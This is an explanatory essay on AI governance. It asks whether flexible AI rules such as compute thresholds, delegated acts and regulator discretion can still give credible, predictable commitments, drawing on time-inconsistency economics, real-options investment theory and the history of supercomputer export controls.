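# Flexible AI rules and credible, predictable commitments

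## What makes a rule flexible and what makes a commitment credible

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) changes faster than legislatures usually work, so many governments that regulate it make their rules flexible. A legislature may let an agency rewrite the details, put an expiry date on a provision, or leave decisions to a regulator's judgment. But the companies and foreign governments that have to plan around these rules want them to be predictable. A company considering an expensive safety programme, or a state considering whether to hold back a military project, wants to know what the rules will require and what its rivals will do for as long as the decision matters. Economists, lawyers and international relations scholars have argued for decades about whether a rule can be easy to change and still provide that assurance.

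### Frontier AI and the rules written for it

Most of these rules concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) counted seven such models in May 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. The list keeps changing as each new generation of models replaces older ones.

Developers need to be able to tell whether a statute covers their models, so it cannot simply refer to "the best models". Lawmakers have mostly settled on a compute threshold, which covers a model if its training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The EU AI Act, a general law on AI, sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. Two state laws on frontier safety, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set it ten times higher, at 10^26.

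Compute is easy to measure, and developers can estimate it before training starts, so they know early whether the rule will cover their model. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper on how to draft such laws, notes this advantage but also points out that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for danger. As algorithms improve, developers can build very capable models with less compute than the threshold. Meanwhile, the number of models above the threshold is growing. Sexton cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that at least 30 models had passed the EU's threshold by June 2025, while only a handful had passed the American one. The projections for 2030 are 357 models above the EU's threshold and 239 above the American one.

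A frontier safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would require large developers to publish such a policy, defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The company writes the framework itself, so it starts out as a promise, unlike a compute threshold, which is a rule that a government imposes.

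### What makes a commitment credible

A commitment is a promise about one's own future conduct. It is credible when others expect the promiser to keep it because breaking it would be difficult or would harm the promiser. If people expect a regulator to follow a policy only because she believes in it, her commitment is not credible in this sense, since the expectation lasts only until she leaves or changes her mind.

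Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*, a primer on the economics of such promises, explains that a commitment can hold because a future policymaker lacks either the opportunity or the incentive to break it. In the classic example of removing the opportunity, a general destroys the bridge behind his own army so that his soldiers cannot flee. Governments can seldom do anything so final, because a legislature can repeal its own laws and abolish the independent agencies it sets up. Their promises mostly have to rest on incentive, so breaking a promise must leave policymakers worse off than keeping it.

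In *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, the political scientist Lohmann (2003) asked why central banks restrain politicians, who create them and could in principle get rid of them. Her answer was the "audience cost", the penalty a government faces from others for breaking a commitment. A government that tampers with its central bank may lose votes, investors may move their money abroad, and other governments may stop cooperating on unrelated matters.

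None of this happens unless somebody recognises the breach. Lohmann compares a man who asks a woman over dinner how she would feel about marrying him with a couple who say yes in church, in front of a priest and their relatives. The man and woman at dinner can later honestly disagree about what, if anything, they promised, but the couple who married in church can't.

The audience must also be able to punish a broken commitment. Voters notice when a government sacks a central banker or, in a small, open economy, devalues the currency, and they can vote the government out. Hardly any voters know that M3 is a measure of the money supply, so a central bank that promises to keep it on target answers to a small circle of specialists. Those specialists can also hurt a government, but in different ways and with different consequences. Lohmann argues that policymakers in effect choose who will monitor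 them when they choose what to promise.

Suppose an AI developer pledges to test every model for dangerous capabilities before release. Unless it publishes the results, only its staff can see whether it kept its word. Even a visible breach does the company little harm unless a regulator can fine it, a court can enforce the pledge, or customers and employees care enough to leave.

### Strict, stable and predictable

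Strictness is how much a rule demands, and of how many people. Stability is how rarely the rule changes. Predictability is how well those affected can foresee what the rule will require of them, whether or not it changes. People often confuse the three, for example when a company asks for "certainty" but wants a less strict rule.

Environmental policy researchers have long distinguished stringency from predictability. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, listed them as separate features when it looked at which policies encourage green innovation, according to *New OECD Report on environmental policy design*. A policy was stringent if its target was ambitious, and predictable if it did not add to investors' uncertainty, so it could be both. The OECD also praised flexibility, but meant the polluter's freedom to choose how to reach the target. In the debate over AI rules, flexibility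 usually means the government's freedom to change the target, which affects companies very differently.

A rule can change every year and remain predictable, as US income tax does. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) raises its tax brackets annually to keep pace with inflation, using a formula based on a consumer price index, so anyone with the index can calculate the new brackets. In September 2026, Bloomberg Tax projected that the top rate of 37% would start above $661,375 for a single person in 2027, up from $640,600, as Randall (2026) reported in *2027 tax rate projections give advisors an early planning edge*. Bloomberg Tax had to work around missing price data for October 2025, which government statisticians had not reported. The IRS released the official figures on November 5, and *IRS Announces 2027 Tax Inflation Adjustments* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives the same threshold of $661,375.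 The projection was correct to the dollar because the formula had not changed.

Suppose a law requires AI developers to exercise "appropriate care", gives no further detail, and goes unamended for twenty years. The regulator ignores it for three years, then fines one company for a practice that all its competitors share. Developers can't tell what the law will require next month, even though its text stays the same.

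Legal philosophers also treat the two qualities as distinct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) lists clarity and stability as separate formal principles, and the concern about unclear laws is that they leave people at the mercy of official discretion. The economist Friedrich Hayek, whom the entry quotes, wanted rules "fixed and announced before-hand" so that people could "foresee with fair certainty how the authority will use its coercive powers" and plan their affairs. He wanted fixed rules for the sake of foresight, which leaves open whether something else could provide it.

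Predictability differs from credibility because people can sometimes predict that a promise will be broken. If legislators ban bailouts of large banks, bankers may accurately foresee that a later legislature will repeal the ban in the next crisis and bail the banks out, as Money and Banking predicts.

### Where flexibility comes from

Here, a rule is flexible when its effect can change without the legislature passing a new law. This can happen in several ways, and each leaves the people affected uncertain about something different.

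Under delegated rulemaking, a legislature authorises an agency to write or update binding rules. The EU often does this by "delegated act", and the AI Act empowers the European Commission, the EU's executive, to amend the compute threshold as technology develops. Agencies can generally move faster than legislatures and draw on more specialised staff. Their rules are also easier to challenge in court than statutes.

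Delegation can be broad or narrow. SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, delegated narrowly. Its final version covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. From 2027 a state agency could have replaced the operations threshold, but changing the cost threshold would have required a new statute. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 delegated more broadly. It told the Department of Commerce to define the whole "set of technical conditions" that would trigger the order's reporting duties, and to keep updating it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* therefore rates the California definition as the less flexible of the two, though both contained a number that officials could change.

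A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026 includes one in the part that would stop US states from regulating the development of AI models, which Roll Call describes as having a "three-year sunset". Displacing state law with federal law on the same subject is called preemption. Everyone knows from the first day when the provision will expire, but not whether the legislature will renew it, replace it or let it expire.

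Regulator discretion is an official's freedom to decide what a rule requires, whom it covers or when to enforce it. For example, the AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, even if the model is below the compute threshold. Sexton points out that the California and New York laws have no explicit equivalent. An agency that uses delegated rulemaking publishes a new text that applies to everyone from then on, whereas an official who uses discretion decides case by case under the existing text. Companies then have to infer the policy from those decisions.

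### Who needs predictability, and for what

A company has to pay for costly safety work well before it knows whether the work was necessary. It may hire a testing team or tighten security around a model months before the model is finished. If the rule requiring this work is then dropped, a competitor that waited has saved the money. If the rule instead becomes stricter in a way the company didn't expect, the company may have bought the wrong thing. And where a law leaves it unclear which models count as frontier models, some companies will do more than it requires out of caution, while others will accidentally do too little and face penalties.

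The problem is older than AI. A government that wants factories has reason to promise low taxes, but once a company has built a factory and cannot move it, the government has reason to raise taxes. Investors who expect this may not build. Money and Banking mentions that a long record of fair treatment reassures investors, as do investment treaties that are costly to break.

A developer may also be more willing to delay a release for another month of testing if it expects its rivals to do the same, since otherwise the delay gives them a month's advantage. In that decision, the rule's content matters less to the developer than whether the regulator will enforce it against everyone. Where no law applies, the developer has only its rivals' own safety frameworks to go on, and must judge how likely the rivals are to follow them when a release is at stake.

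The difficulty is greater for states because no regulator has authority over them. A government considering restraining its own AI programme, say by limiting a military use, needs some reason to expect its rival to do the same and a way to find out if it doesn't. Lohmann's list of audiences helps somewhat, because it includes other governments, which can withdraw cooperation in other areas. But they can only punish what they can see, and much of the work on AI models is hidden from them.

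### Three positions

Writers on rules and commitments have given three main answers to the question of whether flexibility and credibility can go together.

- Flexibility destroys credibility, because a government that is free to change a rule will be tempted to do so once others have relied on it (economists call this time inconsistency).
- Rigid rules are the ones nobody believes, and discretion can make policy more credible and more predictable in the long run, as Cowen, Glazer and Zajc (2000) argue, by revealing information about the people involved.
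- Limited discretion, meaning freedom to change a rule only within bounds, on triggers or by procedures fixed in advance, can deliver both, a position close to that of Halac and Yared (2014), who study how tightly fiscal rules should bind a government that is prone to overspend but cannot foresee every shock.

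## The case for fixed rules

Before 1977, discretion seemed better than rules to many economists. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, a review of that debate, explains that an official with discretion could adopt any good policy a rule prescribed and still depart from it when circumstances changed. Economists who favoured rules, such as Milton Friedman, argued that officials know too little about the effects of their decisions to use this freedom well.

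Kydland and Prescott's argument for fixed rules in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) applies even to a government that understands the economy perfectly and wants exactly what its citizens want.

### Time inconsistency

The simplest example in Kydland and Prescott's "Rules Rather than Discretion" is a flood plain. Suppose that society is better off if nobody builds houses there, but that once houses exist, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. The government announces that it will never build levees. People who want to live there expect the government to change its mind if enough of them build houses. So they build, and the army's engineers then put up the dams and levees. Protecting the houses was sensible once they existed, but society ended up with the expensive result it wanted to avoid. A law against building on the flood plain would have prevented this.

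The no-levees policy is time-inconsistent, meaning that it is the best policy to announce but stops being the best one to carry out once others have acted. The general argument runs as follows:

1. People decide things today, such as where to live or how much to invest, based partly on what they expect the government to do tomorrow.
2. When tomorrow comes, the government can no longer influence those decisions, so it chooses whatever is best given what people have already done.
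3. This usually differs from the policy it would have chosen if it had bound itself in advance, because it would then have counted the policy's effect on people's decisions.
4. People foresee the switch, ignore the announcement and prepare for the policy they expect.

They don't need perfect foresight for this. Kydland and Prescott only assume that people know something about how officials respond to changing conditions.

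The losses from being unable to make binding commitments can be large. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), a background paper on their Nobel prize, describes a government that must raise a fixed sum from taxes on capital and wages. If the government can bind itself, it sets both rates by considering how they will affect saving and work. If it can't, it waits until people have saved and then takes all the income from their capital, because the tax can no longer discourage that saving. Everyone foresees this and saves nothing. The government then has to raise the whole sum from wages, and everyone is worse off than under a binding promise.

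In the Academy's other example, a central bank can reduce unemployment only by creating more inflation than people expected. The resulting inflation is α(1 − k)u\*/γ, where u\* is the normal unemployment rate, k is the fraction of it that the bank aims for, α is how far a point of surprise inflation cuts unemployment, and γ is how much the bank dislikes inflation relative to unemployment. Suppose normal unemployment is 5%, the bank would like 4%, α is 1 and γ is 0.5. If people expected no inflation, the bank would do best to create about 0.7% and bring unemployment down to 4.3%. But people anticipate this, so they expect more inflation, and the bank then has to create even more to surprise them. The process settles at 2% inflation with unemployment still at 5%. A bank that could not create inflation would have the same unemployment and stable prices. A bank that cared more about unemployment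 would end up with more inflation and the same unemployment.

Citizens have always complained about greedy or divided governments, but Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem with discretion surprisingly arises even in a society of identical households. Kydland and Prescott likewise opposed discretion because it meant choosing whatever is best at the moment, not because they thought policymakers were "stupid or evil".

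### Tightening and relaxing AI rules

An AI regulator could face this temptation in either direction.

Suppose a regulator wants developers to build secure facilities for testing dangerous capabilities. She announces that any developer who builds one to a published specification will satisfy the law for five years, and several do. A year later she wants to require more, perhaps permanent access for outside testers. The facilities already exist, and their owners will keep running them as long as that is better than leaving the market, so she can raise her demands without losing any. The new requirement may even be sensible on its own. But developers who anticipated the change will have built the cheapest facility that would pass, or not built one at all.

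Economists call this a hold-up problem. Like the owner of a factory that cannot move, the developer cannot take its money back when the other party changes the terms. Kydland and Prescott saw the problem in the energy policy of their day, when some people proposed a tax to take away the "excessive" profits of oil companies. Supporters argued, correctly, that the tax could not affect wells that companies had already drilled. Kydland and Prescott suspected that companies were holding back from new sources of oil because they expected such measures.

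The regulator may instead be tempted to relax a rule. Suppose she announces that no developer may release a frontier model without three months of testing, and then a foreign company releases a much stronger model. Three months now seems too long, so she shortens it to two weeks, which rewards the developers that had not prepared.

She may have to relax the rule even if no rival appears. If most developers expect leniency and prepare too little, the industry won't be able to comply by the deadline, and enforcing the rule would keep almost every new model off the market. As with the flood plain, the case for excusing developers gets stronger as more of them turn up unprepared, and this can happen without any agreement among them.

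Both temptations discourage spending on safety beforehand, even the temptation to tighten rules for the sake of safety. A public that wants more of this spending may therefore gain by limiting its own regulator's discretion. Kydland and Prescott make a similar point about constitutions. A majority of workers might rationally vote to forbid themselves from seizing capitalists' wealth, because capitalists who feel secure will save and invest more, which raises wages.

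### The value of waiting

In a hold-up, the government has a motive for changing the terms. But doubt alone can also delay investment if the investor can't recover the money and is able to wait.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) uses a widget factory to show why a firm might delay an investment it can't reverse. The factory costs $800 and produces one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory's expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building it immediately yields an expected profit of $300, and business schools would traditionally have told the firm to go ahead. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, however, its expected profit is worth $386 today. Waiting means giving up a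 year's sales, but the firm avoids being stuck with a factory worth less than it cost if the price falls. It should build immediately only if the factory costs less than about $642.

The chance to invest resembles a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. A firm that invests uses up the option, so it should count the option's value as part of the cost. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) built a general theory of investment on this analogy in *Investment under Uncertainty*. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under plausible assumptions a firm may do best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs.

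Much spending on AI safety would be hard to recover. Pindyck's examples of sunk costs include computers, which sell for far less second-hand than new, and hiring and training workers. A company that designs a testing programme around one country's reporting rules may be unable to sell it to anyone.

In an invented example, safety infrastructure costs a developer 100. It is worth 180 to the developer if the rule requiring it survives the coming year, for example because customers and regulators then insist on it, and nothing if the legislature repeals the rule. The rule survives with probability p, so investing now pays 180p − 100 on average. If the developer waits a year and invests only if the rule still stands, it gains 80 with probability p. At a discount rate of 10%, that delayed gain is worth 80p/1.1 today, or about 72.7p.

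If the developer had to invest now or never, it would invest whenever p, the probability that the rule survives, exceeded 100/180, or about 0.56. Because it can wait, it invests now only if 180p − 100 exceeds 72.7p, which requires p to be above about 0.93. It will therefore wait even if it thinks the rule has a 90% chance of surviving.

Suppose the law also imposes a penalty of 50 on anyone who complies late, payable in that later year. Waiting then pays only 30p/1.1, or 27.3p, and the threshold falls to about 0.65.

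| Chance that the rule survives | Invest now | Wait a year | Wait a year, with a late penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 8 | 43.6 | 16.4 |
| 0.70 | 26 | 50.9 | 19.1 |
| 0.80 | 44 | 58.2 | 21.8 |
| 0.90 | 62 | 65.5 | 24.5 |
| 0.95 | 71 | 69.1 | 25.9 |

The penalty works like any other cost of delay, which in Pindyck's account always weakens the case for waiting. But the developer pays it only if the rule survives, and a developer that can escape it by leaving the market will not invest when p is below 0.56, however large the penalty.

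Subsidies are an expensive substitute for a rule that people expect to last. At a p of 0.8, a government that offered the same grant to early and late investors would have to pay 52, more than half the cost of the infrastructure, to make investing now as attractive as waiting. If p were 0.94, the developer would need no grant. Pindyck concludes that stability and credibility may encourage investment better than tax incentives do. He admits that the research was mostly theoretical and did not establish how large the effects are in practice.

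The predictability of a change also matters. In *Wait-and-See*, Stokey (2013) modelled a firm that knows a tax reform is coming but not what the new rate will be. The firm's best strategy always includes a period when it stops investing and stores up projects, followed by a burst of investment once it learns the rate. A change the firm can foresee exactly does not usually cause such a pause. This supports fixing rules in advance, but a rule scheduled to change on a known date in a known way would do just as well.

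Stokey's result also requires that each project belong to one firm. If several firms could take up the same project, they would race to be first and nobody would wait. AI developers do race to build more capable models, but no rival can take away a company's chance to set up its own safety programme. Uncertainty about the rules may therefore delay spending on safety while spending on capabilities continues. The later burst of safety spending would not help with models the company had already released.

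### Legal certainty

Lawyers have an older argument for fixed rules, which concerns fairness as well as investment. It starts from Hayek's view that the law should give people foresight. Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund (2024), in *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act*, applied this argument to the AI Act while the EU was still finalising the text. They cite the legal sociologist Vilhelm Aubert, who listed securing people's expectations as one of the five main tasks of law.

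One of their concerns is the Act's list of high-risk uses of AI, which includes recruitment. Developers of systems on the list must meet demanding requirements for data, documentation and risk management, or face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission can add uses to the list by delegated act, so a developer whose product is exempt today can't be sure it will stay exempt. Advance notice doesn't fully solve this, because some of the requirements concern how the developer built the system. A company that took too little care in collecting and labelling its data may find it very difficult or impossible to comply, even with a year or two to prepare.

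Larsson and colleagues are even more critical of the Commission's power to designate an individual general-purpose model as a systemic risk. They find this power hard to reconcile with legal certainty and think that at worst it comes close to retroactive lawmaking. They also question whether it is constitutional, since the EU treaties let the Commission amend only the "non-essential" elements of a law, and it is odd to call the definition of what a law covers non-essential. But they doubt that the EU's Court of Justice would strike the Act down for this reason.

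Even so, they do not recommend a fixed AI Act. They consider some flexibility unavoidable in such a fast-moving field. The later journal version, *Implications of Regulating a Moving Target* (2025), concludes that the Act's flexible parts make the law less predictable and shift power to the Commission and standards organisations in a troubling way. That supports the claim that flexibility has drawbacks, but leaves open whether they outweigh its benefits.

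In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) goes further, arguing that lawmakers should respond to new technology rarely, modestly and in general terms. But the stable law he has in mind is mostly existing law, such as contract law and the right to sue for harm, which courts extend to new cases one at a time. His main reasons also differ from Kydland and Prescott's. He thinks legislators cannot know enough to write good rules for AI, and that large technology companies will shape whatever rules legislators write.

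Dickinson's proposal would give developers stability but not necessarily predictability. As with a duty of "appropriate care", a developer can't look up how much testing a court will consider careful enough. A court may settle that only after the harm has happened, which leaves the developer with much the same problem as a late designation by the Commission. Developers could tell more easily whether a statute covers them if it set a fixed compute threshold, but Dickinson opposes this sort of technology-specific lawmaking.

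### Fixed rules can still be repealed

The main objection to relying on fixed rules is that a legislature can repeal them. Kydland and Prescott's argument favours a government that cannot change its policy later, and a statute alone does not bind a government in that way. If a regulator feels pressure to relax a rule when a rival pulls ahead, legislators will feel it too. The AI Act came under such pressure soon after it became law. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) discusses a call by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, for a pause. The EU has since postponed some of the Act's deadlines.

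Kydland and Prescott suggested making policy rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies. For instance, Congress could pass laws on monetary and fiscal policy that took effect only after two years. They also wanted rules to be simple, so that everyone would notice when a policymaker departed from them.

Such a delay would help the developer in the worked example. Suppose a repeal took effect two years after the vote and the infrastructure earned the developer 60 in the meantime. Investing now would pay 120p − 40, because a repeal would cost the developer 40 instead of 100. Waiting would still pay 72.7p, since nobody would spend 100 to earn 60 after a repeal vote. The minimum p that justifies investing now would fall from 0.93 to about 0.85. So a statute that makes repeal slower or less likely can be useful even if it isn't permanent. But legislators could also vote to abolish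 the delay, unless a constitution prevented them.

If a fixed rule has an exception for emergencies, somebody has to decide what counts as an emergency. A rival's breakthrough in AI is an obvious candidate, and it is also the event that would tempt a government to relax its rules. The exception therefore brings back some of the discretion that the rule was supposed to remove, and developers would have to guess how officials would use it.

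The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that simple rules leave governments unable to respond to unforeseen events, and that a fixed exchange rate or inflation rate can cause such large swings in output that discretion would have been better. In theory, a government could commit to a rule that specified the right response to every shock, but any rule a legislature could write would be much cruder. Economists therefore looked for other ways to make promises credible, such as a reputation for keeping them or an independent central bank. For AI, an unforeseen event might be a new training method that lets developers build dangerous models far below the compute threshold. A legislature that had promised a fixed threshold would have to leave those models uncovered or break its promise.

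## The case for rules that can change

Supporters of adjustable rules think any technical threshold a legislature sets will eventually go out of date, because it reflects the technology of the year it was chosen. They argue that a rule for AI is credible only if it can be changed, since companies and regulators can see when a rule is out of date and don't expect it to last.

### Supercomputers and a threshold that kept moving

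*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* cites US export controls on supercomputers as a warning. Exporters needed a licence to sell fast computers to countries such as China and Russia, which might use them to design weapons. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress, report that the threshold was 195 MTOPS in 1992. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1992 threshold a company would have needed a licence to export an ordinary office PC to Russia.

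Successive administrations raised the threshold to keep up. These were the main steps for sales to countries such as China and Russia:

| Year | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

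The threshold doubled about once a year, on average, for a decade. But raising it did nothing about clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers linked to work as one. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts when the threshold was 28,000. Each computer in such a cluster was slow enough to export without a licence. Government and industry experts told GAO that MTOPS was an "outdated and invalid" measure that also misjudged new processor designs.

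The President could change the number fairly easily, but replacing the measure, MTOPS, was much harder. In 1995, researchers commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded that MTOPS was a poor benchmark. In 2002, the Commerce Department told GAO that replacing it would take a new statute. President Clinton had said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard to base them on, but a 1998 law required him to keep them. The House rejected a repeal in 2003 by 217 to 207. Commerce adopted a different measure in April 2006, more than ten years after the researchers' conclusion.

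### Why compute thresholds go out of date

The supercomputer threshold had to rise because ordinary machines kept passing it. A training-compute threshold instead becomes too high over time, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less compute.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years at the low end and seven months at the high end. If a government chose a threshold of 10^26 because of what models of that size could do, it would have to cut the threshold tenfold over the same period. Since the estimates differ so widely, a legislature could not confidently write a schedule of cuts into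 the statute. Each cut would also cover more models and developers, on top of the hundreds of models that Epoch AI expects to pass today's thresholds by 2030. If a single consumer chip eventually became enough to train a dangerous model, no compute threshold would work.

Developers can also get around a threshold by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model keeps much of the larger one's ability, though its training may use far less compute than the threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes this as decoupling a model's capabilities from the original training run. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, takes even less compute, typically under 1% of the original amount, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The same paper quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded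 thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

A third way is to spend more compute when the model is in use, for example by letting it reason for longer or produce many answers and pick the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model trained below the threshold as powerful as one above it. But someone who gave a model of GPT-4's level 100,000 times the usual compute might be unable to make good use of most of it. The paper suggests adding a lower threshold, such as 10^24 operations, for models trained to benefit from heavy compute in use. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a single measure that combines the logarithms of training compute and compute in use, each with its own weight.

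These repairs would help for a while, but someone would still have to choose the new numbers and revise them. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a threshold on compute in use would erode for the same reason as one on training compute.

### Why people stop believing in an outdated rule

Kydland and Prescott describe a government that breaks its promise because people have already relied on it, whereas supporters of adjustable rules worry about a government that does so because the promise no longer makes sense.

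Suppose a statute sets a permanent threshold of 10^26 operations, and within three years the most dangerous models are below it while many harmless ones are above it. Companies above the threshold are paying for tests that protect nobody, so they campaign for repeal. Safety advocates have little reason to defend the statute, and the regulator has better uses for its staff than enforcing it. A developer who foresees this when the statute passes won't build expensive testing facilities to comply with it. If an agency could have lowered the threshold, the rule might still cover the most dangerous models, and safety advocates might still defend it.

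The developer in the earlier example will spend 100 on safety infrastructure only if the rule has about a 93% chance of surviving the year. Suppose there is a 30% chance that new technology makes a fixed rule obsolete during the year, and that the legislature repeals 80% of obsolete rules. The fixed rule then has a 76% chance of surviving, so the developer waits. Suppose instead that an agency can amend an obsolete rule, and that 90% of amendments leave the infrastructure useful. The infrastructure then has a 97% chance of remaining useful, so the developer invests.

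This assumes that the agency leaves a sound rule alone. If the chance that it will change a sound rule in a way that wastes the investment is more than about 5%, the developer goes back to waiting. Above 30%, the developer would be better off with the fixed rule. So whether flexibility helps depends largely on how often regulators change rules without a good reason, and the two camps have very different expectations about that.

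The supercomputer controls partly support the argument. By 2002 the State Department was telling GAO that the government could no longer control fast computers effectively. Commerce approved all but one of the 16 licence applications it received in 2001 for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS. The controls had lost much of their effect, but Congress kept them in force for years after critics had declared them meaningless, so an exporter who had bet on repeal would have lost.

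The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), which explains the measure that replaced MTOPS, says that the new formula "restored the credibility" of the controls. The formula did so partly by narrowing them. It gives specialised "vector" supercomputers three times the weight of ordinary processors, and it gives a cluster on a standard network the score of a single machine, however many computers the cluster contains. The government stopped trying to control machines that anyone could assemble from parts and concentrated on those that were still hard to get.

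### Whether broad wording is enough

Legislators might write a law so broadly that it never needs updating. The EU tried something like this in its first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021. The draft defined AI broadly and sorted systems by purpose, so software for hiring or medical use faced stricter requirements than software for entertainment.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The same model could discuss a patient's symptoms or write a poem, so legislators could not sensibly place it in any one category. They added a chapter on general-purpose models, including the compute threshold. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, treats this as proof that nobody can draft a "future-proof" AI law. He argues that broad words can cover new versions of something the drafters had in mind, but not a technology that no longer fits the law's categories. The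 EU was also lucky that the Act was still a draft when ChatGPT appeared.

The episode is good evidence against relying on broad wording, but weaker evidence for giving agencies more power. The legislature rewrote the Act. The Commission could make only "non-essential" changes by delegated act, and a whole new chapter would hardly have counted as one.

Broad wording can also make a law less predictable for developers. The version of SB 1047 that California's Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained on 10^26 operations in 2024. That test would have kept up with better algorithms without amendment. But capability is much harder to measure than compute, and developers generally can't measure it until they have trained the model. Before training, when they most needed to know whether the law covered them, they would have had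 to guess.

### Planning for revision

Schrepel prefers that legislators decide in advance how a law will change. He assessed eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024 against fourteen criteria and found many review clauses and delegated powers, but little that would make anyone use them. In all eight, only the Commission can start a revision. Under the AI Act, it may propose changes in response to a technological breakthrough, but it doesn't have to. It reviews the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year and the Act's governance arrangements every four years.

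His alternative, which he calls adaptive regulation, has four parts:

- **Modular rules.** Fundamental rights and liability stay in the main statute, while officials can quickly update technical matters such as compute limits and methods of risk assessment.
- **Sensing.** Developers send regulators a continuous flow of incident reports and performance data in a form that computers can process.
- **Plural triggers.** National authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups can each start a review when a measure passes a preset level (a device that also appeals to supporters of limited discretion).
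- **Institutional memory.** Permanent bodies record what regulators have learned and coordinate changes across related laws.

Schrepel accepts that constantly changing rules would make it harder for businesses to plan. But he argues that companies can plan around change if they know which parts of a law may change, when reviews take place and what triggers them. Other bodies could force a review that the Commission would prefer to avoid, so his proposal relies far more on the regulator's competence than on its motives. Somebody has to choose indicators that track risk, and those indicators can go out of date, as MTOPS did.

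A developer would know more under this scheme than under open-ended discretion, but it still couldn't predict the rules that matter most to it. Schrepel puts compute limits and assessment methods, which determine whether a model is covered and what testing it needs, in the part of the law that changes fastest. A developer could know that a review was coming without knowing what the new limit would be.

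### Learning from mistakes

Another argument for revision is that regulators don't yet know which problems AI will cause. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026) compare them with the authorities in the early days of steam trains, who, they say, worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and paid too little attention to exploding boilers. They argue that waiting until governments understand AI better, as some people recommend, also shapes how the technology develops. Governments would have to choose between bad rules now and no rules only if they had a single attempt, but they can pass a rule, see how it works and correct it. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser therefore call revision "a crucial feature" of regulating AI.

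The two scholars want regulators to gather evidence throughout a rule's life and to improve their own methods of learning. They acknowledge this is difficult, because agreement on a rule is often hard to reach and institutions tend to prefer stability to revision. Their proposal requires officials who notice their mistakes and are willing to admit them. It doesn't include a timetable or specify what evidence would justify a change, so a company would learn little from it alone except to expect revisions.

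*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more concrete account of how this learning might work. Under the AI Act, a small company that makes recruitment software must meet general requirements such as robustness and human oversight, but the EU has not yet adopted all the technical standards that would spell them out. The company can join a regulatory sandbox, where it develops and tests its system under an authority's supervision. Together they work out what "sufficient" oversight means for this product and write a report that others can use. The paper argues that fixing the details too early would cut this process short, so some legal uncertainty is necessary for learning, even though legal certainty remains the long-term aim.

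The paper also cites surveys in which uncertainty made companies hesitate to invest. A sandbox reduces that uncertainty for the company inside it, but competitors have to wait for the report and then judge whether the authority would treat their own products the same way. The argument is mostly theoretical and does not show that sandboxes have led to better rules.

### Rewriting rules quickly

Regulators may learn which rules to change but still change them too slowly. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider a US licensing system in which developers would have to show that a model is safe before releasing it. They think AI would advance faster than the agency could update its criteria, partly because notice-and-comment rulemaking and White House review can take most of a year. They therefore argue that Congress should exempt the agency from both, and from the Paperwork Reduction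 Act, which would require it to get fresh approval whenever it changed the information it collected from developers. They accept that these procedures protect the public from hasty rules, but think hasty AI development is the greater danger.

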